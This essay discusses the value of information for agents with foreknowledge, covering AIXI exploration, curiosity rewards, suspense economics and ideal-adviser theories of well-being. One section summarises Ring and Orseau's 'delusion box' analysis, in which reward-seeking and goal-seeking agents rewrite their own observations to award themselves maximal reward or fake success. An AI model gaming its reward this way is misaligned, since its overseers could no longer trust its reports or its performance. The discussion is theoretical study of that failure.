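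The trial has no value as information to an agent that already knows the answer. If the untried option pays 0.9, this agent takes it from the first round because it pays more. If it pays 0.3, trying it would earn 0.3 less than the known option and teach the agent nothing. On average the agent earns 0.69 in every round, including the first, so it finishes only 0.21 ahead of the learner, however long the game lasts.

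The result is different if the agent already knows the probabilities. Suppose the untried option makes a fresh draw each round, yielding 0.9 with probability 0.3 and 0.3 otherwise. The option still averages 0.48, and every draw would surprise the agent to some degree. But the agent would learn nothing about the next draw from a trial, so it should always stay with the option that yields 0.6. It would, however, give up as much as 0.09 a round to learn each draw in advance.

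### Why a Bayesian agent can stop too soon

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe an agent that explores at first and then stops for good. One of its two actions always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives no reward until some unknown round, then a reward of 1 in every round from that one on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward, 1/4 to its rewards starting in round 0, 1/12 to their starting in round 1, and ever smaller probabilities to later starts. It values a reward in each round nine-tenths as much as the same reward one round earlier.

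Measure value so that 0.5 in every round is worth 0.5. A wasted round followed by 0.5 for ever is then worth 0.45. Trying the second action in round 0 is worth at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, so the agent should explore. Now suppose that it tries again in round 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the second action will ever pay is down to 1/103, so another trial is worth at most

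$$\frac{1}{103}\times 1 + \frac{102}{103}\times 0.45 \approx 0.455$$

which is less than 0.5. The agent never tries the second action again. (By the same calculation, one failure in round 8 or later would be enough to stop it.)

If the second action does start to give reward in round 1,000, the agent will collect 0.5 a round forever when it could have had 1. Nothing will alert it to this, because every prediction it makes about its own rewards comes true. Its surprisal is zero in every round, as it would be with foreknowledge, but information still has value for it. Learning whether the second action gives reward yet, without having to try it, would be worth up to about 0.005, a 1/103 chance of gaining 0.5. Finding out by experiment would lose it about 0.05.

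An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected reward eventually approaches the best it could get from the position it has reached. *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) proves that AIXI is not always asymptotically optimal, and extends the result to any fixed prior. AIXI can fall short of this standard without making a mistake. If an agent's prior leads it to value a piece of information at 0.005, then declining to give up 0.05 of reward for it is the best choice by the agent's own credences, even when the information would correct them.

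The prior can do much more damage than this. For any course of action that a computer could follow, Leike and Hutter construct a prior that keeps AIXI to it. They add an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the course, and gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. This environment gets a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. Both predict the same percepts on the course, so nothing AIXI sees there can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.1, AIXI remains about 91% sure that departing would end all reward. Departing is therefore worth at most 0.091, so AIXI stays on the course as long as it expects a value above 0.1 from doing so.

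With such a prior, AIXI would stay with the option that gives a reward of 0.6, no matter how many rounds were left. In another example from Leike and Hutter, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. Their prior can make AIXI keep using a method that gets only one digit in three right, although random guessing would get half right. The threat does not affect AIXI's choices if it cares only about the next reward. Bayesian exploration also succeeds in some restricted kinds of world, where every mistake is reversible and the agent looks further and further ahead.

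These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the programming languages behind them unnatural. But program length depends on the language, and they know of no satisfactory account of which languages are natural. "From AGI to ASI" describes AIXI as the upper bound of a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by their simplicity. This is true by definition when AIXI and the measure use the same weights, but Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI can score close to the minimum when the weights differ.

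### Exploring whatever it costs

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than it calculates to be best. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which extends this theory to several agents learning at once, recommends Thompson sampling. An agent using this method occasionally picks an environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current credences, and acts for a while as though that environment were the true one. In the example with the delayed payments, it would sooner or later pick an environment in which the second action had already started to pay, try that action, and discover that it had. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq, which explores with a probability proportional to the information gain it expects. This probability goes to zero as Inq runs out of things to learn.

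Both agents are asymptotically optimal in some sense. Cohen and colleagues prove that this guarantee is dangerous. If an agent is asymptotically optimal in the stronger of two senses, then for any event, with probability 1, either the event will happen or the agent will run out of opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed positive probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, either something destroys the agent or it loses the ability to destroy itself. They call this loss being incapacitated and compare it to a mental hospital taking away a patient's pens.

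The proof relies on far-fetched environments. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action nine times without benefit. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but would give it the maximum reward forever after a tenth try. An agent that must eventually do well in every computable environment can't ignore this one, so it tries again. If that fails, the same argument applies to an eleventh try. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%.

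The theorem assumes that the true environment doesn't offer nearly maximal reward for ever, since an agent that had found such a reward could safely stop looking. It also exposes a weakness in its standard of optimality, which counts an agent in an inescapable trap as optimal because no other agent could do better from there. One of the paper's three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, and he thinks AIXI is similarly reasonable when it gives up on risky experiments.

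Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information it expects to gain, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose. In the long run Mentee does at least as well as its mentor and almost never defers, but its safety depends on the mentor knowing which actions to avoid. An agent that knew the true environment would need neither a mentor nor experiments, since it would already know which actions were fatal.

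### Four agents and a box

The agents discussed so far value information only as a means to reward. An agent could also value information for its own sake, and a trial could then be worthwhile even if it lowered expected reward. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan as AIXI does but have different utility functions. They write ρ(h) for the total initial weight of the environments consistent with the history h.

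The utility of a reward-seeking agent, such as AIXI, is the reward it receives. A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has achieved its goal, and each round of delay halves the value of achieving it. A prediction-seeking agent gets 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. A knowledge-seeking agent's utility is −ρ(h), measured a fixed number of rounds ahead, so it tries to rule out as much as possible by then.

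Ring and Orseau then gave each agent a "delusion box", a device that can rewrite its observations before they reach it. The reward-seeking agent uses the box to set its reward to 1 in every round. Suppose it expects to earn an average of r̄ without the box and thinks the box exists with probability P. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P). It will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is about 71% if r̄ is 0.6. It can leave the rest of its observations unaltered, so it can still observe the world accurately.

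The box can save the goal-seeking agent time. If the agent can fake success in three rounds but would need ten to actually achieve the goal, a 1/128 probability that the box exists is enough to make trying it worthwhile. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to feed itself an easily predicted sequence, and so stops observing everything else.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box, because it can't learn which environment is behind the box from observations it has written for itself. Suppose four environments are equally likely at the start. If the agent covers up its observations, all four remain consistent with its history and its utility is −1. If it looks and can rule out three of them, its utility is −1/4.

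Ring and Orseau's informed knowledge-seeking agent also avoids the box, even though it already knows the true environment. It uses that knowledge to plan, but it still measures success by how many environments its observations would rule out for an agent starting from the original weights ρ. It therefore seeks observations that would surprise such an agent. The informed prediction-seeking agent likewise still makes its predictions from ρ.

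The result changes if an agent also uses its full knowledge in its utility function. An agent with foreknowledge gives the true environment a weight of 1 from the start, so in the example with four environments, its utility is −1 whether it looks or not.

| Agent | What the learning agent does with the box | What it does with foreknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Sets its reward to 1 | The same |
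| Goal-seeking | Fakes success if that is quicker | The same |
| Prediction-seeking | Makes its observations predictable | Predicts everything anyway, so it is indifferent |
| Knowledge-seeking | Leaves its observations alone most of the time | Has nothing left to rule out, so it is indifferent |

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the most suitable design for a general artificial intelligence, because it is the only one of the four agents that behaves as its designers intended. They describe their case as a set of arguments with few full proofs. Their recommendation is also limited, because an agent whose only goal is to learn about the world has no reason to be careful with anything in it.

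### Rewards for curiosity on a screen of random noise

Ring and Orseau's environments are all deterministic programs, so every observation that the agent couldn't predict rules some of them out. In a random world, an unpredictable observation may rule out none of them, and an agent that seeks the most unpredictable observations will sit in front of a screen of white noise. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that the noise distracts the agent from working out which environment it is in.

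In 2013 Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter defined a knowledge-seeking agent for random environments, which maximises its expected information gain. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI and its relatives, classes this agent as a utility agent, which needs no outside source of reward. It explores better than AIXI because it never has to stop exploring to collect a reward. In deterministic computable worlds it is strongly asymptotically optimal and also learns what would have followed from actions it didn't take.

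Jürgen Schmidhuber reached a similar idea by building learning machines. In 1990 he rewarded a machine in proportion to the errors of its predictor, the part that forecasts what it will observe next. He hoped that large errors would lead to learning. The following year he pointed out that such a machine would concentrate on whatever it could never predict, so he rewarded improvements in the predictor instead. *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (Schmidhuber, 2006) sets out the general scheme. After each observation the predictor learns, and the machine tests the old and new versions on everything it has observed so far. The reward, called learning progress, is the reduction in total error.

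A single pixel that turns black or white at random, with equal probability, is enough to distinguish the three rewards. Suppose one agent initially treats every possible bias of the pixel as equally likely. For learning progress, suppose the predictor's first forecast is 0.5, each later forecast is the proportion of white observed so far, and the error is the squared difference between forecast and result.

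| What the agent has | Expected surprisal of the next frame | Expected information gain | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience of the pixel | 1 bit | 0.28 bits | 0.25 |
| 100 frames, half of them white | 1 bit | 0.007 bits | 0.0025 |
| Known chances | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Foreknowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an agent knows the probabilities and is rewarded for surprisal. It can get 1 bit per frame forever by watching a pixel that is randomly black or white with equal probability, or a million bits per frame from a screen with a million independent pixels of this kind. If it were rewarded for information gain or learning progress instead, it would have no reason to look at the screen even once, because it already knows the probabilities.

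Information gain and learning progress differ when computing power is limited. Suppose the screen shows distant digits of pi. AIXI would soon work out what it was looking at and could then predict every digit. A limited learner might see only noise for years, then notice the pattern and collect a large reward. In one version of Schmidhuber's scheme, the predictor can keep relearning from stored observations, so the reward may come from thinking about old evidence. An agent that has already drawn every conclusion can't earn reward this way. His theory of art also concerns limited observers. He suggests that people choose songs with patterns they haven't learned yet but can learn quickly, rather than a song they have just heard ten times or one in a completely unfamiliar style.

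*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) observes that many theories of this kind place no limit on the agent relative to its environment. If a world always has more regularities than the agent can store or compute, there may always be progress left to make, but an agent without limits can eventually run out of things to learn. If its initial credences have finite entropy, meaning that its average surprisal on learning the true environment would be finite, it can gain only a finite amount of information.

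An agent with foreknowledge already knows what it would see after any act, so all three rewards are zero for every act. If it wanted only one of them, it would be indifferent among all its acts, including those that would destroy it. Schmidhuber's framework also allows an external reward, such as one for reaching a goal set by a teacher. If the agent's total reward were the sum of its curiosity reward and this external reward, foreknowledge would reduce the curiosity reward to zero, and the agent would pursue the external reward as efficiently as possible.

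### The dark room

Some neuroscientists and philosophers think that brains avoid surprise rather than seek it. Under the theory of predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses both perception and action to reduce its prediction errors. It can correct a prediction to match the input, or move the body so that the input matches the prediction. The standard objection is that a creature built like this should find a dark, quiet room, where nothing unpredictable happens, and stay there until it dies.

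Clark (2017), in *A nice surprise?*, answers three versions of the dark-room objection. The first is that a creature that minimised prediction error would stay in a dark room and starve. Friston and others reply that creatures like us don't expect to sit hungry in the dark, so we would have many prediction errors there. Clark thinks this is right but incomplete, because any behaviour can look optimal if a theorist is free to choose the creature's expectations. He adds that the brain also has to predict signals from the gut and the blood, and that it gives more weight to errors that matter for survival.

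The second version is that the creature would survive but lead a dull, repetitive life. Clark answers that the same weighting systems can make moderate novelty attractive, and that a population does better if some members are more adventurous. The third version, which is harder to answer, is that people seem to want novelty far beyond any use they have for it, as the history of art suggests, and a creature whose ultimate aim is zero error could never share that attitude.

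Clark argues that replacing the aim with a better one cannot work, even if the new aim resembles what infants seem to prefer. Infants of seven and eight months are most likely to look away from events that are very predictable or very unpredictable, which suggests a preference for something in between. But an agent that seeks ever more successful predictions could spend its life arranging coloured tiles into larger and larger patterns. One that aims to keep reducing its errors, as Schmidhuber's machines do, would be content in a dark room with a computer and an endless supply of fairly easy puzzles. In Clark's view, people avoid these outcomes because their cultures keep giving them new things to predict, such as books, theories and games.

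His answer to the third version therefore relies on people being unable to predict what their culture will produce next. His answer to the first relies on a special sense of "expect". Someone in a famine may be almost certain that she will be hungry tomorrow, so her hunger will have a surprisal close to zero. If her brain still "expects" food, in the sense that drives her to look for it, this expectation works much more like a utility than a credence.

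Perfect foreknowledge completely separates avoiding surprise from fulfilling a built-in "expectation". Every room has a surprisal of zero for an agent that foresees everything, so if it wanted only to avoid surprise, it would have no more reason to enter a dark room than to stay out. If it also had a built-in "expectation" of being fed, it would leave the room to get food, even though it already knew exactly where the food was and how it would taste.

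## A spectator who wants to be surprised, and an adviser who knows every experience

Many people who have recorded a football match try not to hear the score before they watch it. They aren't going to bet on the match, so the score can't help them choose anything. Good's theorem suggests that hearing it should be worth zero, but they behave as if it were worth less than zero. In *Suspense and Surprise*, Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015) explain this by supposing that people enjoy having their beliefs change.

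### Utility from changing one's mind

In their model, a viewer learns the outcome of a match or a novel in stages and conditionalizes at each one, so the credences she might have next always average to the one she has now. Surprise is how far her credence has just moved, and suspense is how far she can expect it to move next. Writing p(t) for her credence in a home win after stage t, the simplest versions are

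$$\text{surprise at } t = |p(t) - p(t-1)|, \qquad \text{suspense at } t = \sqrt{E_t\bigl[(p(t+1)-p(t))^2\bigr]}$$

where E_t is her expectation at stage t. Here is a match in three stages, first for an ordinary viewer and then for one who already knew that the home team would win:

| | Ordinary credence | Movement | Credence with foreknowledge | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick-off | 0.5 | | 1 | |
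| Home team scores early | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Visitors score twice | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Home team wins | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.5 | | 0 |

Like information gain, this kind of surprise is close to zero when an improbable detail, such as the exact spot where the ball goes out of play, barely changes anyone's opinion about who will win.

Suspense also depends on what could have happened but didn't. Suppose that when the ordinary viewer's credence was 0.8, it had a 5/6 chance of moving to 0.9 next and a 1/6 chance of moving to 0.3. The expected next credence is 0.8, and the standard deviation around it, which is the suspense, is 0.22. If the only possibilities had been 0.79 and 0.81, the suspense would have been 0.01.

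### How to reveal a result

A match has only so much uncertainty to give up. However the news arrives, if the viewer knows the result by the end, the variances of her credence at each stage have an expected sum of

$$p(0)\,(1-p(0))$$

This is because successive movements are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the final credence. That credence is 1 with probability p(0) and otherwise 0. Ely and colleagues call the total variance a budget of variance. It is 0.25 for an even match and 0.16 for one with a 0.8 favourite. For a viewer with foreknowledge it is zero, however the story is told.

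Suspense is the square root of the variance, so the total is greatest if the budget is spread evenly. In an even match with four stages, each stage should have a variance of 1/16 and a suspense of 1/4, for a total of 1. Revealing everything at once gives 1/2. The first stage should move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, and after that each stage either confirms the leader or reverses the viewer's opinion:

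| Stage | Credence in the leader if confirmed | Chance of a reversal | Credence in that team after a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 15% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 9% | 0.07 |
| 4 | 1 | 7% | 0 |

The plot twists get bigger and rarer, roughly as they do in a detective story. Existing sports can't follow this pattern, partly because the losing team can equalise and make the result more uncertain. The paper suggests rules that would work, in which the last team to score wins and the goal shrinks as the game goes on.

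The best plan for surprise is different. In an even match with three stages, the first stage should move credence to 0.25 or 0.75. The second should, with equal probability, either settle the match or return credence to 0.5, and the third should settle the match if it is still undecided. A match settled at the second stage has a total surprise of 0.5, no more than a spoiler would have given. A match that lasts all three stages has a total of 1, so the average is 0.75.

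Watching only the matches that go the distance reduces surprise if the viewer knows they were chosen that way. Suppose a friend who won't reveal the score tells her that the match was one of the exciting ones. She now knows that the first big swing will be reversed, so she ignores it and keeps her credence at 0.5 until the final stage. Her total surprise falls from 1 to 0.5. Ely and colleagues make the same point about a television channel that repeats only famous comebacks.

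There is some evidence that real audiences have these tastes. Buraimo, Forrest and colleagues (2020), in *Unscripted Drama*, used nearly 50,000 minutes of television audience figures for English Premier League football and found that demand was partly driven by suspense, surprise and what they call shock (the difference between the current probabilities and those before the match). *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) reports that the same definition of suspense helped to explain what people felt in an experiment with a card game based on blackjack. However, a 2011 study by Nicholas Christenfeld and Jonathan Leavitt claimed that readers prefer stories with spoilers. Ely and colleagues reply that this held only when the experimenters announced the spoiler separately instead of working it into the text, so the readers may have been responding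 to what they thought the experimenters wanted.

### Why Good's theorem doesn't apply

Good's agent can always ignore a signal and be no worse off, because her utility depends only on the act and the state of the world. This isn't true of a viewer who enjoys surprise. If she hears the score and then watches the recording anyway, she has chosen the same act in the same state of the world, but she enjoys it less. In the three-stage match, a spoiler moves her credence by 0.5 at once and leaves nothing to move it later, so on average it lowers her utility by 0.25, even though it is true and free.

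In 1978 the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus gave axioms for preferences about when uncertainty is resolved. Suppose someone has an even chance of winning a prize worth 1 next year and can't affect the result or prepare for it. On the ordinary theory, her prospects are worth 0.5 whether she hears the result today or next year. Kreps and Porteus let today's value be a curved function of the expectation she has after hearing any news today. If the function is a square root, hearing today gives her √1 or √0, an average of 0.5, while waiting gives her √0.5, or about 0.71, so she would rather wait. If the function is a square, the figures are 0.5 and 0.25, so she would rather know now. If she is already certain of the result, she values the two dates equally, whatever the function.

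If an agent prefers to learn news later, Ramsey's convex graph can become concave, and information then has negative value even though nobody misuses it.

In 2001, Andrew Caplin and John Leahy applied this framework to feelings of anticipation. They pointed out that people might bet on their own team to make a match more suspenseful. Other economists model people who would rather have all their news at once.

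These people can all be coherent. Their credences can obey the laws of probability, and the viewer can maximise expected utility if "the home team won and I found out in the last minute" counts as a different outcome from "the home team won and I knew all along". She pays to avoid the score because she wants an enjoyable evening, not because she is worried about her later choices, as the risk-averse agent in Allais's lottery is.

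### What someone who knows the result can do about it

Suppose an agent would love to be surprised but predicts everything perfectly. No match or message can surprise her, so she wouldn't pay for a ticket for the sake of surprise, or pay to avoid a spoiler.

She can still think that ignorance would be better. A viewer who doesn't know the result of a three-stage match gets 0.75 on average, so she would gain from forgetting the result beforehand, and no message could give her that gain. This is consistent with information having zero value to her, because forgetting is not a signal. Conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, so she would need a drug or some other way of erasing her memory. She can also foresee the surprise she wants. On Monday she can be certain that a goal will astonish her on Saturday, provided she has forgotten about it by then.

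Her foreknowledge may also be useful for other things. Suppose that she values a unit of surprise as much as a unit of winnings, and can bet 1 on a home win at even odds or decline. Over many even matches, the averages would be:

| | From betting | From surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never knows the result in advance | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Knows throughout | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Knows, bets, then forgets | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

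At these stakes she would rather be an ordinary viewer than a perfect predictor, and if the bets were twice as large she would rather be the predictor. Forgetting gives her both, but she has to forget the bet as well. She only bets when the home team is going to win, so a betting slip in her pocket would be a spoiler. (Going from certainty back to 0.5 is also a movement of her credence, but the definitions cover only changes that come from conditionalizing, and no one would enjoy it as a surprise.)

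She might try forgetting only the matches that last the full length, which would give her a total of 1 each time. But if she remembers this rule, or could guess it from her own tastes, she is in the same position as the viewer with the helpful friend and gets 0.5. To avoid this, she has to either forget the rule too or watch some dull matches.

She could instead limit her foresight in the first place. If she predicts things by working them out, she could choose not to predict the match. She wouldn't know which matches were worth leaving unpredicted, so she should expect 0.75. She would also have to avoid predicting Sunday's newspapers, her neighbours' conversation on Sunday and her own mood that evening, since she could infer the result from any of them.

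Either way, she is not a perfect predictor while she is being surprised. An agent can want to be surprised by an event she foresees, but it can't surprise her while she still foresees it.

### Variety that one sees coming

A taste for variety is much easier to satisfy, because it can be about what happens instead of what anyone believes. Suppose that a dinner is worth 1 if the diner has never had the dish before and 0.5 if she has. Compare three ways of planning ten dinners, all with dishes that are new to her at the start:

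| Ten dinners | Value of the dinners | Surprisal if she knows only the chances | Surprisal with foreknowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same dish every night | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten dishes from a printed menu | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin chooses between two dishes each night | about 6 | 10 bits | 0 |

An agent who wanted surprisal would toss the coin, but if she had foreknowledge she wouldn't care which plan she followed. One who wanted variety would choose the printed menu with or without foreknowledge. She can know what the ninth night's dinner is and how it will taste, and still prefer it to eating the first dish a ninth time. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky treats human boredom as a value of roughly this kind, which an artificial mind might lack.

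Forgetting doesn't help this diner. If she forgets nine dinners of stew, the tenth may surprise her, but she has still had stew before.

It is less clear whether foresight could tell her how a new dish will taste. Philosophers who study what makes a life go well have argued about a similar question.

### Advisers who know everything

Some philosophers think that what is good for a person depends on what she wants. But what people want can reflect their ignorance. In an example from *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009), someone would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to. Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and others have therefore proposed that a person's good depends on what she would want if she were fully informed. According to Sobel, the information is meant to show her what each option would be like. He compares it to a careful test of ice cream,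 in which the taster cleans her palate between flavours.

We can imagine the fully informed version of a person as an adviser, who has to know what it would be like to live each of the lives open to that person. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this approach is unworkable, and Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raised related objections. Baker argues in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* that an omniscient agent could not deliberate. He also summarizes an objection he finds in both Sobel and Rosati, that a fully informed person can't know what it is like to be surprised or to have a novel experience, and so isn't fully informed after all.

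*Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's paper by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, sets out Sobel's argument as a series of cases. The adviser's judgement is supposed to be infallible, but she may be missing something if she hasn't lived the lives, and if she has lived them one after another, the earlier ones have changed how she experiences the later ones. For example, a first love is different for someone who remembers forty others, and someone who has lived in great cities can't find out what it is like never to have wanted to leave a village.

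To avoid this, the adviser could forget each life before starting the next, so that its first experiences would be new to her, as the match is to the football viewer. But unlike the football viewer, who forgets only to enjoy the match, the adviser has to reach a verdict. If she judges while living one of the lives, she may contradict what she said while living another, and the theory needs a way to decide which verdict counts. If she waits until she remembers them all, she no longer judges as someone to whom the experiences are new.

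Rosati's version is about character more than memory. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, she considers a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of "resolute obtuseness". A person can try both liquorice and peach ice cream without changing her tastes, but appreciating the sympathetic life fully takes a sympathetic person, and the obtuse life takes a different sort. An adviser who could appreciate both would be such a chameleon that she would have no personality of her own from which to prefer either.

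Rosati also doubts that a person has any reason to listen to such an adviser. If the adviser feels the pain of friends who have been told their faults, but the person herself feels nothing, the adviser's wishes may not move her.

### Replies

Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He suggests replacing "everything there is to know" with everything the person is capable of knowing, a change Rosati might accept. In his thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Gerald Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals about what sort of person to be are part of what motivates her, so the theory can take them into account. According to Gwern, Beaulieu also argues that someone with enough memory could appreciate very different points of view.

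Gwern's own answer is to drop the requirement that the adviser never make a mistake. Suppose a bomb will destroy a planet if a certain computer program ever halts. No general method can tell which programs halt, so any moral theory may give the wrong advice about the bomb. If the possibility of error refutes the adviser theory, it refutes every other moral theory too. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis Gwern also describes, would have the adviser compare lives two at a time and use points to break ties. The ranking would be rough, but so are people's rankings of ice cream. A reader of Gwern's outline adds that if equally well-informed advisers disagree about two lives, perhaps neither life is better.

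These replies seem right if the adviser is only a guide to what is good for someone, since a guide can be slightly wrong about this. They are weaker if her preferences *make* something good for that person, as Sobel says subjectivists believe. There would then be no facts about the person's good apart from her verdict, so it isn't clear what she could be wrong about.

In a more direct reply, also reported by Gwern, Anton Tupa argues that an adviser can judge a life without taking up its point of view. He doubts that knowing what something is like is an evaluation of it in any important sense. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* applies Sobel's objections to a proposal for working out what people value, and a comment on that essay gives a good reason to agree with Tupa. A heroin addict knows what his life is like better than anyone and thinks heroin is an excellent idea, but most people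 would not want his verdict to decide whether they should take up heroin. The commenter would have the adviser predict how the person would feel in each life and then judge the lives by one settled set of values, so the adviser would not need to forget anything.

The same comment answers another of Sobel's worries, that an adviser used to perfection might find ordinary human life so poor that she would recommend death. She would be judging ordinary life as a loss compared with her own, when she should compare the lives available to the person she is advising.

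### Knowing that it will happen and knowing what it is like

Knowing that an experience will occur is different from knowing what it is like. Suppose an agent with foreknowledge has never tasted pineapple and will taste it on Thursday. She knows when it will happen to the minute, how her nerves will respond, that she will smile, and every word she will use to describe it, but she may not know how it tastes.

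A reader of Gwern's outline compares Sobel's argument to a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She seems to learn something when she first sees red. One view is that she learns a new fact. If so, an agent who is certain of every truth about what will happen must already know the corresponding fact about pineapple, even if nobody can say how she learned it, and she will learn nothing on Thursday. David Lewis held instead that Mary gains no new information, only the ability to imagine and recognise red. On his view, our agent can have complete foreknowledge and still be unable to imagine the taste until Thursday.

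In either case, the agent would not pay for a sample to help her choose lunch. The ordinary person in Sobel's example has to taste pineapple to find out whether she likes it. This agent already knows how much she will enjoy the pineapple, how much she would have enjoyed the melon, and which she would have preferred if she had tried both.

Knowing what surprise is like is harder for her than knowing the taste of pineapple, because foreknowledge prevents her from being surprised. But she may still know what it is like. Most adults know what it was like to believe in Father Christmas, although they can't believe in him now. An agent who became a perfect predictor last year can remember earlier surprises, and one who forgot a result for an evening can remember that evening after her foreknowledge returns. If she has always had foreknowledge, she has no such memories, so she would have to imagine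 surprise or forget something to find out.

This could give her a reason to forget even if she doesn't enjoy being surprised. Forgetting wouldn't improve her choices, because she already knows how each of them would turn out, so she would have to want the acquaintance for its own sake, as someone might want to taste pineapple once in her life. But she doesn't need to forget anything to taste pineapple for the first time. She can foresee all of Thursday's lunch and still get what she wants from it, which is her first taste.

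## An omniscient agent deciding what to do

An agent who foresees everything also foresees her own acts. If she is going to order pineapple at lunch on Thursday, she is already certain on Monday that she will, and that she won't order melon. It isn't obvious that she still has a choice to make, and if she doesn't, there is no decision for information to improve.

### Can anyone predict and decide at once?

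Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that nobody can coherently deliberate about what to do while predicting what she will do. His weaker claim is that someone choosing between pineapple and melon must regard each as a serious possibility, one that her firm beliefs don't rule out. His stronger claim is that she shouldn't assign any probability to choosing either fruit, even an intermediate value such as 70%.

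Levi argues from betting. Suppose she prefers pineapple to melon, and a bookmaker offers her a ticket that pays 1 if she orders pineapple. She can buy the ticket and then order the pineapple, so she should be willing to pay any price up to 1. If her credence equals her fair price, as it does for a bet on a horse, she must be certain that she will order the pineapple. By the weaker claim, the melon is then no longer an option. The same reasoning would leave only the best options in every choice, so a rule to choose the best would never exclude anything. Levi thinks rules of choice must sometimes exclude something, so he concludes that she has no such credence.

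Rabinowicz reconstructs a related argument by Wolfgang Spohn in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* Suppose an agent would order melon only if doing so earned her more than 4. If a ticket that pays 15 if she orders melon costs 10, she will buy it, order the melon and gain 5. If the ticket costs 4 and pays 6, she would gain only 2, so she won't. The two bets have the same odds, so her willingness to bet doesn't measure how likely she thinks she is to order the melon.

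Rabinowicz accepts that bets can't measure these credences, but he denies that this means she has none. He also finds a gap in Levi's argument. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate together, but he shouldn't accelerate if he has any doubt that he will swerve. Likewise, a person who might not order the pineapple has reason not to pay the full price for the ticket. Levi replies that buying the ticket and ordering the pineapple is a single option under her control, so she has nothing to doubt. But he also says that a price set in this way doesn't reveal a degree of belief, so he and Rabinowicz disagree less than they seem to. They still disagree about whether credences about one's present options have any use. Levi thinks they have none in deliberation, while Rabinowicz thinks they could save time, because an unattractive option that she is unlikely to choose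 anyway doesn't deserve much thought.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, objects that people make such judgments easily. A diner who is still deciding what to drink can think herself more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol. On Levi's view, any credences she had about dinner would vanish when she began to deliberate and return when she finished, although she had learned nothing to justify either change. She would also lack credences about other events that she linked to her choice. Similarly, if someone choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq believes that his wife will worry if and only if he chooses Iraq, he couldn't have a credence about whether she will worry.

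Hájek adds that a rational person needn't be certain that she will choose rationally, and may need time to work out which option is best. If Levi means an ideal agent who sees the best option immediately, then in Hájek's view it is her rationality that crowds out deliberation. Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, think that Levi's thesis has a valid core and that some of the dispute arises because people use words like "credence" differently.

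Most of Hájek's replies defend people who are unsure what they will do, so they don't help an agent with foreknowledge. But he also replies that being certain you won't order the white wine doesn't make you unable to order it, and this does apply to her.

### Baker's three premises

Baker starts from Levi's slogan and argues that perfectly rational omniscient agents are impossible. His argument has three premises:

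1. If a perfectly rational agent knows that she will do something, she can't deliberate about whether to do it.
2. Every perfectly rational agent can deliberate about some possible act.
3. An omniscient agent knows, for every possible act, whether she will do it.

An omniscient and perfectly rational agent would have to be able to deliberate about something, but would already know too much to deliberate about anything.

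The first premise is too strong, because people often know what they will do by having decided to do it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a volunteer whose brain chip lets neuroscientists control his thoughts and behaviour. They tell him they will send him for a walk at lunchtime, and he believes them, so he predicts that he will go without having decided to. If he had decided to go, he would also have had a view of his future, but it would have been based on his reasons for walking instead of evidence that he was likely to walk.

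Baker calls knowledge of one's own acts deliberative if it rests on a decision, and non-deliberative if it comes from anything else, such as a brain scan, an oracle or past habits. Only non-deliberative knowledge makes deliberation pointless. Someone can have both, for example if he decides to mow the lawn and then hears from an infallible oracle that he will. Baker thinks it would be irrational for him to go on deliberating after hearing the oracle.

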